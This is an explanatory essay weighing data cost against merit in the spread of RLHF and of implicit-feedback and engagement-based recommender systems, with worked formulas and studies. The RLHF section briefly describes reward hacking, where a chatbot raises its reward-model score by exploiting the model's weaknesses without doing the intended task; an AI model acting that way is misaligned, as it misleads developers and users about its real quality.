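# How cheap data shaped which alignment methods became standard

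## What training data costs and why it might decide the method

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people want. Much of that work happens in training, where an alignment method applies a learning rule to data that gives some indication of what people want. For example, a video service may log how long people watch and train its system to recommend videos that keep them watching. A chatbot company may pay people to choose between two answers and train its model to write more answers like the ones they choose.

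Some of these pairings became standard across the industry, while others stayed mostly in research papers. The best-known standard for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually uses people's choices between two answers as training data. Methods like this may have become standard mainly because the data they need was cheap and plentiful (the data-cost account), or mainly because they were better in theory or in performance (the merit account). These explanations are harder to tell apart than they look, partly because "cheap" can mean several things.

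### The kinds of data

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have had a headache for three days and that ibuprofen is not helping, and asks whether to see a doctor. The chatbot's developer wants to know whether its answer was good.

Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgment of an answer. A user or an annotator paid by the developer can rate the answer, say four stars out of five. An annotator can also pick the better of two answers to the same question, which produces a comparison label. A user can tap a thumbs-up or a heart in the chat window, which is called a user reaction. An engagement log is implicit feedback. The developer's servers record, for example, that the user kept chatting for ten minutes and came back the next day. The developer infers a preference from that, but the inference is unreliable because a frightened user may also keep chatting.

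Other kinds of data are harder to collect. A doctor could write a demonstration, the answer the chatbot should have given, for the model to imitate. Or the doctor could correct the chatbot's reasoning step by step, approving the question about fever, striking out a wrong dose and writing in the right one. Finally, the developer could wait to find out whether the headache went away, and whether the user saw a doctor in time if they needed one. This delayed outcome is probably the closest of all to what the user cared about.

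A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can mean different things depending on what prompted it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which classifies types of feedback, separates feedback that people volunteer from feedback they give when asked. A user who rarely rates responses probably feels strongly when they do, and a developer who treats that rating like an annotator's routine judgment will misread it.

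### RLHF in outline

RLHF has three steps. First, developers collect judgements of a model's outputs, usually comparison labels. Second, they train a separate reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a score, until the answers people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into the probability of a preference. Third, they train the chatbot by having it write answers, scoring them with the reward model, and making high-scoring answers more likely.

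The last step usually includes a penalty for moving the chatbot too far from its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), explains that the reward model is imperfect, and without the penalty the chatbot may drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's weaknesses. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

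For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The team first trained the model on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, a preliminary stage that most RLHF pipelines share. It then fitted the reward model to judgements on 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning ran on another 31,000 prompts, which needed no labelling.

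Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and people cannot score them all, so a reward model saves labour by scoring attempts in their place. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled this approach up to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They called direct human scoring "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and one of their four requirements for a solution was that it be "economical with user feedback". Cost was therefore a design constraint from early on, but it was not the only one. They also wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it.

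### What "cheap" means

The obvious measure of cost is price per label. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert puts the price of one human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that of a label from a language model at under a cent. Engagement logs cost almost nothing per record, because the product generates them anyway. Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture based on the textbook, that the label is free when a program can check the answer, as with an instruction to reply in lowercase.

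Human labels cost more than their invoice price. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at roughly $500,000 over six weeks. That would buy 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons at $1 to $10 each, but buyers discard much of the early data while working out with the vendor what they want. Buyers also need a team with software ready to use the labels.

Price isn't the only limit on how much data a developer can collect. The supply of paid labels grows with the budget, while the supply of logs and user reactions grows with the number of users. A company with a popular product can therefore have an enormous supply of logs and reactions but very few paid labels, and a university laboratory may have neither.

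Delay matters because developers train in rounds. Comparing two answers about a headache takes minutes at most, but finding out whether the advice worked may take weeks, and by then the developer may have replaced the model that gave it. Hiring can also add delay, since Lambert reports that buyers must book annotators for mathematics or coding weeks ahead. Although people usually describe comparison labels as the cheap option, they lose more of their value to delay than demonstrations do. Comparisons work best when the answers come from the current model or a close relative, while a good demonstration stays useful for the next model too.

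The skill a task requires also affects what the data costs. Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, and corrections take relatively high effort and depend on the evaluator's ability, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a critical review. But comparisons can require expertise too. Anyone can pick the kinder of two answers about a headache, but it may take a clinician to see that the kinder one overlooks a warning sign. The review cites an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. Cheap labels from non-experts can hide quality problems that only a paid expert would catch.

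The last component is information per label. A label that picks one of *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so the maximum is one bit for a comparison without ties, about 2.3 for a five-star rating and three for an eight-point scale. A label reaches its maximum only if every option was equally likely beforehand. If the developer could already predict the winner of a comparison with 90% confidence, the label carries about 0.47 bits on average.

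A comparison doesn't record how much better the winner was. In an example from *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations*, answers of type A always look worth 1 to the evaluator, while answers of type B look worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the other 60%. B is worth 4 on average, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a method that learns only from which answer won will favour A. Asking evaluators for scores would capture this difference, but people find scoring harder than comparing, and they calibrate their scores poorly.

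| Kind of data | Who supplies it | Typical delay | Most that one label can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-star rating | User or paid annotator | Seconds to minutes | About 2.3 bits |
| Comparison label | Annotator, user or language model | Seconds to minutes | 1 bit |
| User reaction (thumbs up or down) | User | Seconds | 1 bit |
| Engagement log | Nobody on purpose | Minutes to days | A detailed record of uncertain meaning |
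| Demonstration | Someone who can write a good answer | Minutes to hours | A whole text |
| Step-by-step correction | Usually an expert | Minutes to hours | A verdict on each step, plus new text |
| Delayed outcome | The user's later life, if anyone follows up | Weeks to years | Often 1 bit: it went well or it did not |

A label can be cheap but still cost a lot relative to the information it gives the developer. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, cites a finding that annotators take only about three times as long to write feedback as to state a preference. Three comparisons yield at most three bits, and a sentence such as "the dose is wrong for a child" surely holds more than that, so written criticism may well be cheaper per unit of information. But the review adds that fitting such feedback into the RLHF pipeline is not straightforward, and information that a method cannot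 use is worth little to the developer. Because the value of data depends on the method that learns from it, it is hard to treat data cost and method quality as competing explanations for which methods became standard.

Developers sometimes discard detail from data they have already collected. Lambert recounts that developers in some early work on language models had annotators mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced each mark to a win or loss before fitting the reward model. This cut each mark from up to three bits of information to one. The developers had already paid for the full ratings, so price cannot explain why they discarded the detail.

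### Three strengths of the data-cost account, and its rival

The data-cost account comes in three strengths, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The claim that cheap data shaped which methods became standard can be made in three forms. The weak form is that cheap data affected only the timing. The same methods would have won anyway, but they spread when they did because their data had become affordable. Few people would dispute this. The middle form is that cheap data decided between methods that were about equally good. The strong form, the only one that implies a loss, is that developers passed over a method that would have produced better-behaved systems because its data cost too much.

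To be useful, the merit account should mean that the winning methods would have won even if all the data had cost the same. If "better" means "better for the money", then every win for cheap data also counts as a win on merit, and the two accounts no longer disagree.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an openly released language model, gives both cost and merit as reasons for using reinforcement learning. Many of the developers at first preferred demonstrations, which offered a "denser signal", and reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability. They changed their minds because reinforcement learning "proved highly effective, particularly given its cost and time effectiveness", which sounds like the data-cost explanation. The paper also argues that demonstrations have a ceiling. Annotators vary in how well they write, and a model that imitates them learns their bad answers too and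 cannot do better than the best writer among them. People can still judge between two answers that they could not have written themselves. This argument rests on merit and would hold even if demonstrations were free. The developers were looking back on a project that had worked, so their account can't settle how much each reason mattered.

### What each account predicts

The accounts lead to different expectations in three situations.

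A sudden fall in the price of one kind of data can help show whether cost or merit drives the choice of method. If cost drives it, developers should soon move towards methods that use the cheaper data, whether or not anyone has shown those methods to be better. A lower price alone should change little if merit drives the choice, because developers would move when someone shows better results. Labels from language models cost less than a hundredth of what human labels do, and Lambert says that this difference opened RLHF experiments to people who could not previously afford them. That fits the weak form of the cost explanation well. But the quality of the data rose as its price fell, so the timing of the switch fits both explanations. In the lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, Lambert says that data from language models became useful for this kind of training only with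 models of GPT-4's class, because earlier ones were too unreliable to produce or supervise it.

Developers do not seem to always use the cheapest data they have. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are nearly free to any company with users, and some algorithms can learn from them directly, yet Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on pairwise comparisons. This is evidence against a crude data-cost account, but not against more careful versions, which do not require the cheapest option to win every time. Cost can still influence the choice of data. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* warns that cost pressure will push companies to take feedback from their own users, at the risk of biased or even poisoned data.

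If merit decides the method, developers should pay for expensive data when it works better, so those cases are the best test. Some developers apparently do pay. According to Lambert, frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive moat, even though academic studies find that labels from language models perform comparably. This is evidence against the strong claim that cost decides the method, at least for companies with money. It may support that claim for everyone else, since human data protects the laboratories' lead only if rivals can't get it, and many new teams skip it altogether because collecting it is so expensive and laborious. Cost could therefore determine the standard method for the rest of the field while the richest laboratories remain free to choose on merit. Outsiders can check little of this because the laboratories do not disclose their mix of human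 and machine labels.

The strong form of the claim is the hardest to prove. It requires evidence that a method gave better results than the standard one and that developers passed it over because of what its data cost. Showing that a method needed expensive data and never caught on is not enough, because developers may have kept to the standard method out of habit (Lambert calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law"), or the alternative may have worked badly or been hard to build.

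## How activity logs replaced ratings in recommender systems

A recommender system is software that chooses which films, songs or posts to show each person. In the 2000s, research on these systems relied heavily on star ratings, a form of explicit feedback. By the mid-2010s, the large services mainly used implicit feedback, meaning logs of what people clicked, watched and skipped. The price of the data does not explain much of this change, because users supplied both ratings and logs for free.

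### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix was still mainly a company that rented out DVDs by post. It offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its members' star ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. The company wanted better recommendations, but according to Amatriain (2013), in *Big & Personal*, it needed "a proxy question that was easier to evaluate and quantify". The proxy was the root mean square error (RMSE) of the predicted ratings:

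RMSE = √[ (1/*N*) × Σ (predicted rating − actual rating)² ]

Here *N* is the number of ratings to predict, and the sum runs over all of them. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, a competitor's account of the contest, describes RMSE loosely as the average error. A prediction of three stars is off by one if the true rating is four. Because the formula squares each error, missing one film by two stars raises the RMSE as much as missing four films by one star each. Cinematch's RMSE was about 0.95 stars, and the winner had to lower it to about 0.86.

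Netflix gave the contestants about 100 million ratings and posted their scores on a public leaderboard. A year in, a team called Korbell had improved on Cinematch by 8.43% after spending more than 2,000 hours combining 107 algorithms. Netflix found that a simple blend of the two best algorithms achieved most of that gain, with an RMSE of 0.88. The company adapted both to handle the more than 5 billion ratings it held by then, and put them into service.

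The better of the two was matrix factorization, which gives every viewer and every film a short list of numbers. One number might come to reflect how much a viewer likes action, and the matching number how much action a film contains. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the predicted rating. The algorithm finds the numbers by fitting them to existing ratings, so nobody defines these qualities in advance.

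BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the Netflix Prize in 2009. A rival alliance of dozens of teams had reached the same score, but Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009) reports that BellKor had submitted 24 minutes earlier. Netflix never deployed the winning system, which blended hundreds of models. Amatriain writes that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering effort, and that by then the company's interests had moved beyond predicting ratings.

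Netflix already had the ratings, so the cost of data played no part in that decision. The small benefit of lowering RMSE further mattered more. People give the same film different ratings on different days, which limits how accurately any system can predict them. Researchers call this limit the "magic barrier", and Amatriain says the Prize's target was already fairly close to it. RMSE also treats the step from one star to two as equal to the step from four to five, but users may not see it that way. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) repeats an old criticism that ratings only put films in order.

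Even a perfect prediction of ratings would not have produced a good list of recommendations. Amatriain and Basilico (2012), in *Netflix Recommendations*, explain that ranking films by predicted rating alone brings up titles that are too niche or unfamiliar. It also leaves out films that people would happily watch but not rate highly. A basic remedy was to add popularity:

score = *w*₁ × popularity + *w*₂ × predicted rating + *b*

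Netflix could learn the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ from its records of what members had played. The predicted rating had become one input to a system trained to predict what members would play.

### What streaming changed

Netflix launched its streaming service in 2007, a year after announcing the Prize. With DVDs, members chose a film days before they watched it, and Netflix learned nothing while they were watching. According to Gomez-Uribe and Hunt's *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015), a star rating was the main evidence that a member had watched the disc at all. With streaming, Netflix could record what each member played, on which device and at what time of day, and which recommendations they had passed over. It could also see whether someone had finished a video or given up partway, according to a company blog post quoted in Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That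 Won* (2012).

Netflix logged far more plays than ratings. MediaPost's *75% of Netflix Users Select Movies Based on Recommendations* (2012), citing a talk by a Netflix data scientist, reports 30 million plays and 4 million ratings a day from a little over 25 million users. That is more than one play per user each day, but only about one rating for every six users.

Four million ratings a day is still an enormous amount of data, and it cost Netflix almost nothing, so price per record doesn't explain the shift to activity logs well. Supply explains it better, because everyone who uses a streaming service leaves a log, while giving a rating takes effort and most people don't bother. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* that explicit feedback comes from a small share of users, which biases it towards the more expressive ones.

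In 2017 Netflix replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down to get more people to give explicit feedback. Chatbot companies later adopted the same buttons. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* reports that ratings activity rose by 200% in tests. The tests ran for about a year on millions of subscribers, according to Liedtke (2017), *Netflix is looking for a thumbs-up as star ratings fade away*. One problem with stars was that members thought the stars shown beside a film were an average of other people's ratings, as on a restaurant site, when they were a prediction personalized to each member.

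Netflix chose thumbs over the more detailed star ratings because people would use them. A thumb carries at most one bit of information, compared with about 2.3 bits for a star rating. But three thumbs for every star rating provide up to three bits, so thumbs may have brought in more information overall.

Netflix also doubted what the stars meant. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017) reports that Todd Yellin, a Netflix vice-president, saw a big gap between how people rated films and what they watched. His example was someone who would give five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler comedy. Such ratings can be sincere, since someone can think the documentary is the better film and still want a comedy after work. Netflix makes its money when people find something to watch tonight, so it found the viewing record more useful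 than the ratings.

### How a recommender learns from logs

Logs are harder to learn from than ratings because they contain almost no clear negatives. A viewer who has never played a film may dislike it, may have seen it elsewhere, or may never have noticed it. If developers train only on plays, every example is positive, and a model can fit the data perfectly by predicting that everyone likes everything. If they count every unplayed film as a dislike, the model learns to rank unplayed films low, including the ones it should recommend.

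In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), Hu, Koren and Volinsky proposed a widely used solution and tested it on television viewing records. Their method keeps matrix factorization but splits each log entry into a guess about what the viewer likes and a level of confidence in that guess. Koren and Volinsky were also on the team that won the Netflix Prize.

The guess *p* is 1 if the viewer has watched the title and 0 if not. The confidence is *c* = 1 + *αr*, where *r* is the amount of watching (1 for a full viewing, 2 for two) and *α* is a constant that the developer sets. The method then looks for a list of numbers *x* for each viewer and *y* for each title that make this total as small as possible:

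Σ *c* (*p* − *x*·*y*)² + *λ* (Σ‖*x*‖² + Σ‖*y*‖²)

The first sum runs over every pair of viewer and title, including pairs with no viewing. The product *x*·*y* is the predicted preference, which the method calculates the same way as a predicted rating. The second part keeps the numbers small so the model does not just memorise the log.

Hu, Koren and Volinsky found that an *α* of 40 worked well. This value gives a title someone has watched once a confidence of 41, and a title they have never watched a confidence of 1. Suppose that people with similar tastes to Ana's keep watching a film she has never played. The model can predict a preference of 0.8 for her, and the error adds only 1 × 0.8² = 0.64 to the total. If it predicts 0.2 for a film she has watched once, the error is also 0.8 but adds 41 × 0.8² ≈ 26. The missing play is therefore weak evidence against the film, and the habits of similar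 viewers can easily outweigh it. The system recommends the unwatched titles with the highest predicted preference.

A service can be highly confident that someone watched a programme without knowing whether they liked it, since they may have fallen asleep in front of it. Services can reduce the ambiguity by recording which titles a member was shown but didn't choose, but Gomez-Uribe and Hunt point out that people's moods differ from one session to the next and that many households share an account. Another family of methods learns from pairs of items instead of judging each one alone, and assumes that people prefer what they clicked to what they didn't.

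The page design also affects what a log means. *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm* (Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims, 2018) describes an experiment in which 578 people picked a film from a browsing page. The researchers treated opening a film's details as a sign of interest, and varied how much information each film displayed at first and whether users had to click for more or could just hover over the poster. They found that such choices could improve the feedback data without making the page worse to use. To measure the quality of the data, though, they had to ask people how much they wanted to see particular films, on a seven-point scale. Developers need to compare their logs with at least some explicit feedback to know what the logs mean.

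### Why developers trusted the logs

Between 2011 and 2016 the anthropologist Nick Seaver did fieldwork with people who built music recommenders in the United States. *Captivating algorithms* (Seaver, 2018) describes how people in the field were losing confidence in predicted ratings. User studies had found that, beyond a certain point, better predictions of ratings did not make users more satisfied. In 2012 the field's main conference held a workshop on evaluation "beyond RMSE" (root-mean-square error, a measure of how far predicted ratings are from actual ones), and two years later Netflix's head of algorithm engineering showed a slide with "RMSE" crossed out.

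Developers turned to logs partly because streaming produced millions of skipped songs and abandoned videos, which they read as a kind of rating. Seaver found that they also considered the logs "more truthful" than what users said on purpose. Seaver traces this belief to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studies what people do and sets aside what they say about themselves. On this view, it is an advantage that people leave logs without thinking about it.

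As the data changed, companies began to judge recommenders by what Seaver calls "captivation metrics", such as session length and how many people return each month. One chief scientist at a music service talked about both making sure the music was "awesome" and getting new listeners "hooked", and saw no conflict between the two. Treating continued use as a sign of satisfaction suited both the developers who wanted to help listeners and the managers who wanted to keep them. Listeners who stayed also left more data, which the company could use to improve their recommendations and keep them listening.

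Seaver's account supports both explanations of the switch, merit and availability. Ratings had stopped producing improvements that users noticed, and logs were plentiful just when companies needed a replacement. An ethnographer can record the reasons developers gave but can't measure how much each one mattered. The question seems to have been less pressing for the developers because they believed logs were truthful, and so could regard the most plentiful data as also the best.

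The belief that logs are more honest than ratings has become harder to defend, because users have learned that the system records what they do. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 people who use feeds such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and found that many click or skip to steer what comes next. A user who is tired of a repetitive feed may skip videos they would normally enjoy, and a system that treats those skips as spontaneous dislike will misjudge what they like. Interviews with 34 active users don't show how common this is, but such behaviour takes away the main reason for trusting logs over ratings.

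### From clicks to watch time

For some years YouTube chose videos to maximise clicks. A click mostly reflects how appealing the title and preview image are, so a video with a misleading title can get as many clicks as a good one. In 2012 YouTube began optimising for a combination of clicks and watch time. It reported that clicks fell at first but more users kept coming back in the long run, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

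Clicks and watch time come from the same logs and cost about the same to collect, so cost can't explain why YouTube switched from clicks to watch time. The switch is fairly strong evidence that YouTube chose watch time on merit. But both signals were cheap, so we can infer little from the switch about how either would have compared with a more expensive one.

"Better" here also meant better at keeping users. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt defend that standard for Netflix, arguing that because members pay monthly and can cancel at any time, maximising revenue is "fairly equivalent" to maximising the value members get. The argument is reasonable, but it is weaker for a service that people use out of habit and later wish they had used less. It is weaker still for a free service funded by advertising, because users never have to decide whether it is worth paying for.

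### Evidence that engagement ranking works

Most large social platforms now rank posts mainly by predicted engagement. A typical system estimates the probability of each action a person might take on a post, such as clicking, liking or commenting, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. Many platforms used to show posts in chronological order, and some have kept a group of users on a nearly chronological feed for comparison.

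Users given a chronological feed spend much less time on the platform. Cunningham and colleagues collect the public results. In a 2018 experiment at Facebook, time spent fell by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In longer experiments in 2020, it fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter has kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper found that they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. At the workshop, participants from several platforms said that such users were also less likely to stay, and that the effects lasted for months or years.

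These tests are good evidence that ranking by engagement does what companies want, but weaker evidence that engagement is the best signal to rank by. They compared the normal feeds with feeds that had hardly any ranking, and none compared a feed that learned from logs with an equally sophisticated one that learned from ratings or surveys. The normal feeds also contained rules about quality, so the tests did not isolate the effect of engagement ranking. Those rules probably explain why, in the 2020 experiments, the chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

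### What the costlier signals added

Platforms have known for years that engagement can mislead them. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Many participants at the workshop had also seen posts with high predicted engagement score worse on quality.

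A quality score is a platform's estimate of how good a post is, regardless of who is looking at it. It may come from paid raters, from a model trained on their ratings, or from simple rules. Facebook once removed many of these scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were slightly more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube also saw a short-term effect reverse when it demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had overtaken the comparison group's by three months.

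In both cases the more expensive signal did better by the platform's own measures, but only for a company willing to wait. Cunningham and colleagues say that the experiments used to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks. A platform that relied on them alone would have concluded that quality scores hurt its business. So the main obstacle to this method was delay, and the price of paying raters may have mattered less.

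Surveys about single posts get closer to what users think. A platform asks a small random sample of users a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" It then trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, much as an RLHF developer trains a reward model on a limited number of comparisons. Random sampling gives less weight to the minority of very active users who dominate the data from both logs and buttons. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using such surveys.

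The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model accounts for only about 4% of the variation. But ranking does not require accurate predictions for each post. If predictions and answers roughly follow a bell curve, the top tenth of posts by predicted answer will have predictions averaging 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Showing only those posts would raise the average answer by about 0.35 standard deviations (1.75 × 0.2). A platform would lose some engagement by doing this, so in practice it ranks posts by a mix of predicted answers and predicted engagement.

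The published results show modest improvements. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In 2022 it tried a model that predicted dislikes, using signals such as the small cross that hides a post. Although users press negative buttons only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3%, and what the company called viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

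Surveys are flawed too, because people tend to answer four or five on a five-point scale and small changes in wording can change their answers. For example, asking whether a post makes you angry gets different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models predicted which users would stay, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by surveys improves retention.

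Outside researchers have tested stated preferences too. Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). They asked people about the tweets that the engagement algorithm chose for them and about those in a chronological feed. The algorithm showed more angry tweets and more tweets hostile to the reader's political opponents, and readers did not prefer the political tweets it picked. Cunningham and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the paper, reported that people's wish to see the algorithm's tweets was 0.18 standard deviations lower when the tweets were political. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what readers said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but the new ranking may also have favoured tweets from the reader's own side.

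The strong data-cost claim, that companies passed over a better method because of the price of its data, only partly fits this record. The largest platforms paid for raters and surveys and used the results, but in rankings that still run mainly on predicted engagement. Cunningham and colleagues see "much unrealized potential" in the other signals and name the quantity and quality of the data among the main barriers. Academic research has a data problem too. Said and colleagues complain that the field still treats behaviour as truth, and that most papers test their methods on one or two standard datasets. Such tests reward a system for finding what users have already found for themselves. Collecting new judgements from users would help, they write, but is probably difficult to scale.

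### Why well-being is so hard to measure

A platform could also try to rank posts by their effect on people's lives. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes in ranking typically move broad measures, such as well-being or political polarisation, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Detecting effects that small requires a large number of participants.

Suppose a platform gives one random group a new ranking, leaves a second group on the old one, and later asks both how satisfied they are with their lives. Let *d* be the true difference between the two averages, in standard deviations. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The number of answers they need from each group is then

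*n* = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 16 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because *d* is squared, an effect a fifth of the size takes 25 times as many people.

| Effect to detect (standard deviations) | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,400 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 160,000 |
| 0.002 | 4,000,000 |

A well-funded university team could reach the sample size in the first row, but realistically only a large platform could reach the one in the third. These figures include only the people who answer. If one user in twenty replies, the platform has to ask 3.2 million people in each group to detect an effect of 0.01.

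The last row matches a problem Netflix had in measuring member retention, its main goal. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt consider a change of 0.1 percentage points in retention when about half of members stay, which is an effect of 0.002 standard deviations. They estimate that detecting it requires roughly 2 million members per group, which is what the formula gives without the allowance for an 80% chance of detection. Netflix records retention automatically for every member, but retention changes so little that the company also judges its algorithms by viewing time, which correlates strongly with retention and responds more readily.

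In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about their well-being. Some of them had spent six months without a recent change meant to promote "meaningful social interactions", and the survey found no difference in general well-being between them and the rest. If the two groups were about equal in size, the survey had a more than 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02, so a large average effect of this change is unlikely. The change may still have had serious effects on a minority, since an average change of 1% across all users may be a change of 10% for a tenth of them. Experiments on individual users also miss effects that work through other people, such as publishers who change what they write in order to rank higher.

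Sample size is a smaller obstacle to testing a ranking than to training one, because a test only compares two finished rankings, while a system in training has to learn which posts to show. Someone who sees 200 posts a day will have seen 18,000 after three months, and one answer about their well-being gives almost no indication of which posts helped. The activity log, by contrast, has an entry for every post. Even a platform that cared only about well-being would therefore need a faster signal to train on, and would have to show that this signal predicted well-being.

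## The formula shared by search ranking and RLHF

The reward model in RLHF learns from pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other. Many systems that rank search results and products also learn from pairs, often with the same formula. If RLHF took the formula from systems built to exploit free click logs, then cheap data influenced the choice of method years before anyone hired annotators to compare chatbot answers. But the two fields may instead have borrowed it separately from an older source.

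### From two scores to a loss

Suppose a model gives item A the score *a* and item B the score *b*. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(*a*) leaves only the difference between the scores, *d* = *a* − *b*:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.731 and a lead of 2 gives 0.881.

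Training also needs a loss, a number for how badly the scores fit the labels. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of their separate probabilities, and good scores make that product large. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives something to minimise. The loss for one label is therefore

loss = −log P = log(1 + exp(−*d*))

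where *d* is now the lead of the item that the person chose. Say A leads by 1. If the person chooses A, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If they choose B, an outcome to which the model gave a probability of only 0.269, the loss is 1.313. The gap between the two losses always equals the lead, so a confident mistake costs more than a hesitant one.

Each label moves the scores in proportion to the probability the formula gave the opposite label. When A leads by 1, a label favoring A widens the lead in proportion to 0.269, and a label favoring B narrows it in proportion to 0.731. If 73.1% of people prefer A, these changes cancel out on average and the lead settles at 1. The scores therefore reflect how many people agree, but still not how strongly they feel.

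Liu, Shi and Sun point out that comparisons can only determine differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the probabilities. A reward model's score for a single answer therefore means little on its own, since an answer can score higher than every alternative and still be bad.

The idea behind the formula comes from psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed that each item makes an impression that varies at random around its position on a hidden scale, and that people pick whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. He modeled this variation with a bell curve. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the logistic version, for experiments in which each judge compares only some of the items.

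### What a click reveals

Search engines collect something like comparisons without asking users for them. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Thorsten Joachims observed that earlier methods of training a search engine typically needed relevance judgements from experts, and that users rarely volunteer any. He described whatever information developers could extract from click logs as "virtually free", though it was difficult to work out what a click means.

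People click high-ranked results more often whether or not those results are relevant, a tendency researchers call position bias. Hardly anyone would scroll far enough to click a result at rank 10,000, even if it were the best page on the web. Researchers also can't tell from clicks whether the results were any good. Joachims cites logs from a university search engine that ran three ranking methods of clearly different quality. The average rank of the clicked links was almost the same for all three (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04). Users apparently clicked the most promising links they saw, however good or bad those were.

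Joachims therefore read a click only as a preference for that result over the skipped results above it. Suppose someone clicks results 1, 3 and 7. If they read from the top down, they saw result 2 and skipped it before clicking result 3, so they preferred 3 to 2. By the same reasoning, they preferred 7 to 2, 4, 5 and 6. The click on result 1 yields no comparison because nothing is above it. The rule also yields no comparisons for results 8 and below, which the user may never have seen.

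Every comparison obtained in this way favours a lower result over a higher one, so a model could fit them all by reversing the old ranking. To prevent this, Joachims added 50 artificial comparisons for each clicked result, each ranking that result above another randomly chosen candidate.

### Testing the rule with eye tracking

The rule assumes that people have looked at the results they skip. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, checked this by tracking students' eyes while they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. They got usable recordings from 29 students in a first phase and 16 in a second. In the second phase, they swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the whole page for others, and none of the students suspected anything.

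Before clicking the third search result, students had looked at the second 83% of the time and the first 74% of the time. The assumption that users have looked at the results above the one they click is therefore reasonable but not always true.

The study also found that people trust the search engine's order. Students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. In the normal and swapped conditions of the second phase, students who clicked only one of the two chose the first in 34 of the 36 cases where independent judges considered it more relevant, and still chose it in 15 of the 24 cases where the judges considered the second more relevant. A developer who counted each click as a vote for the page would reinforce whatever ranking was already in place.

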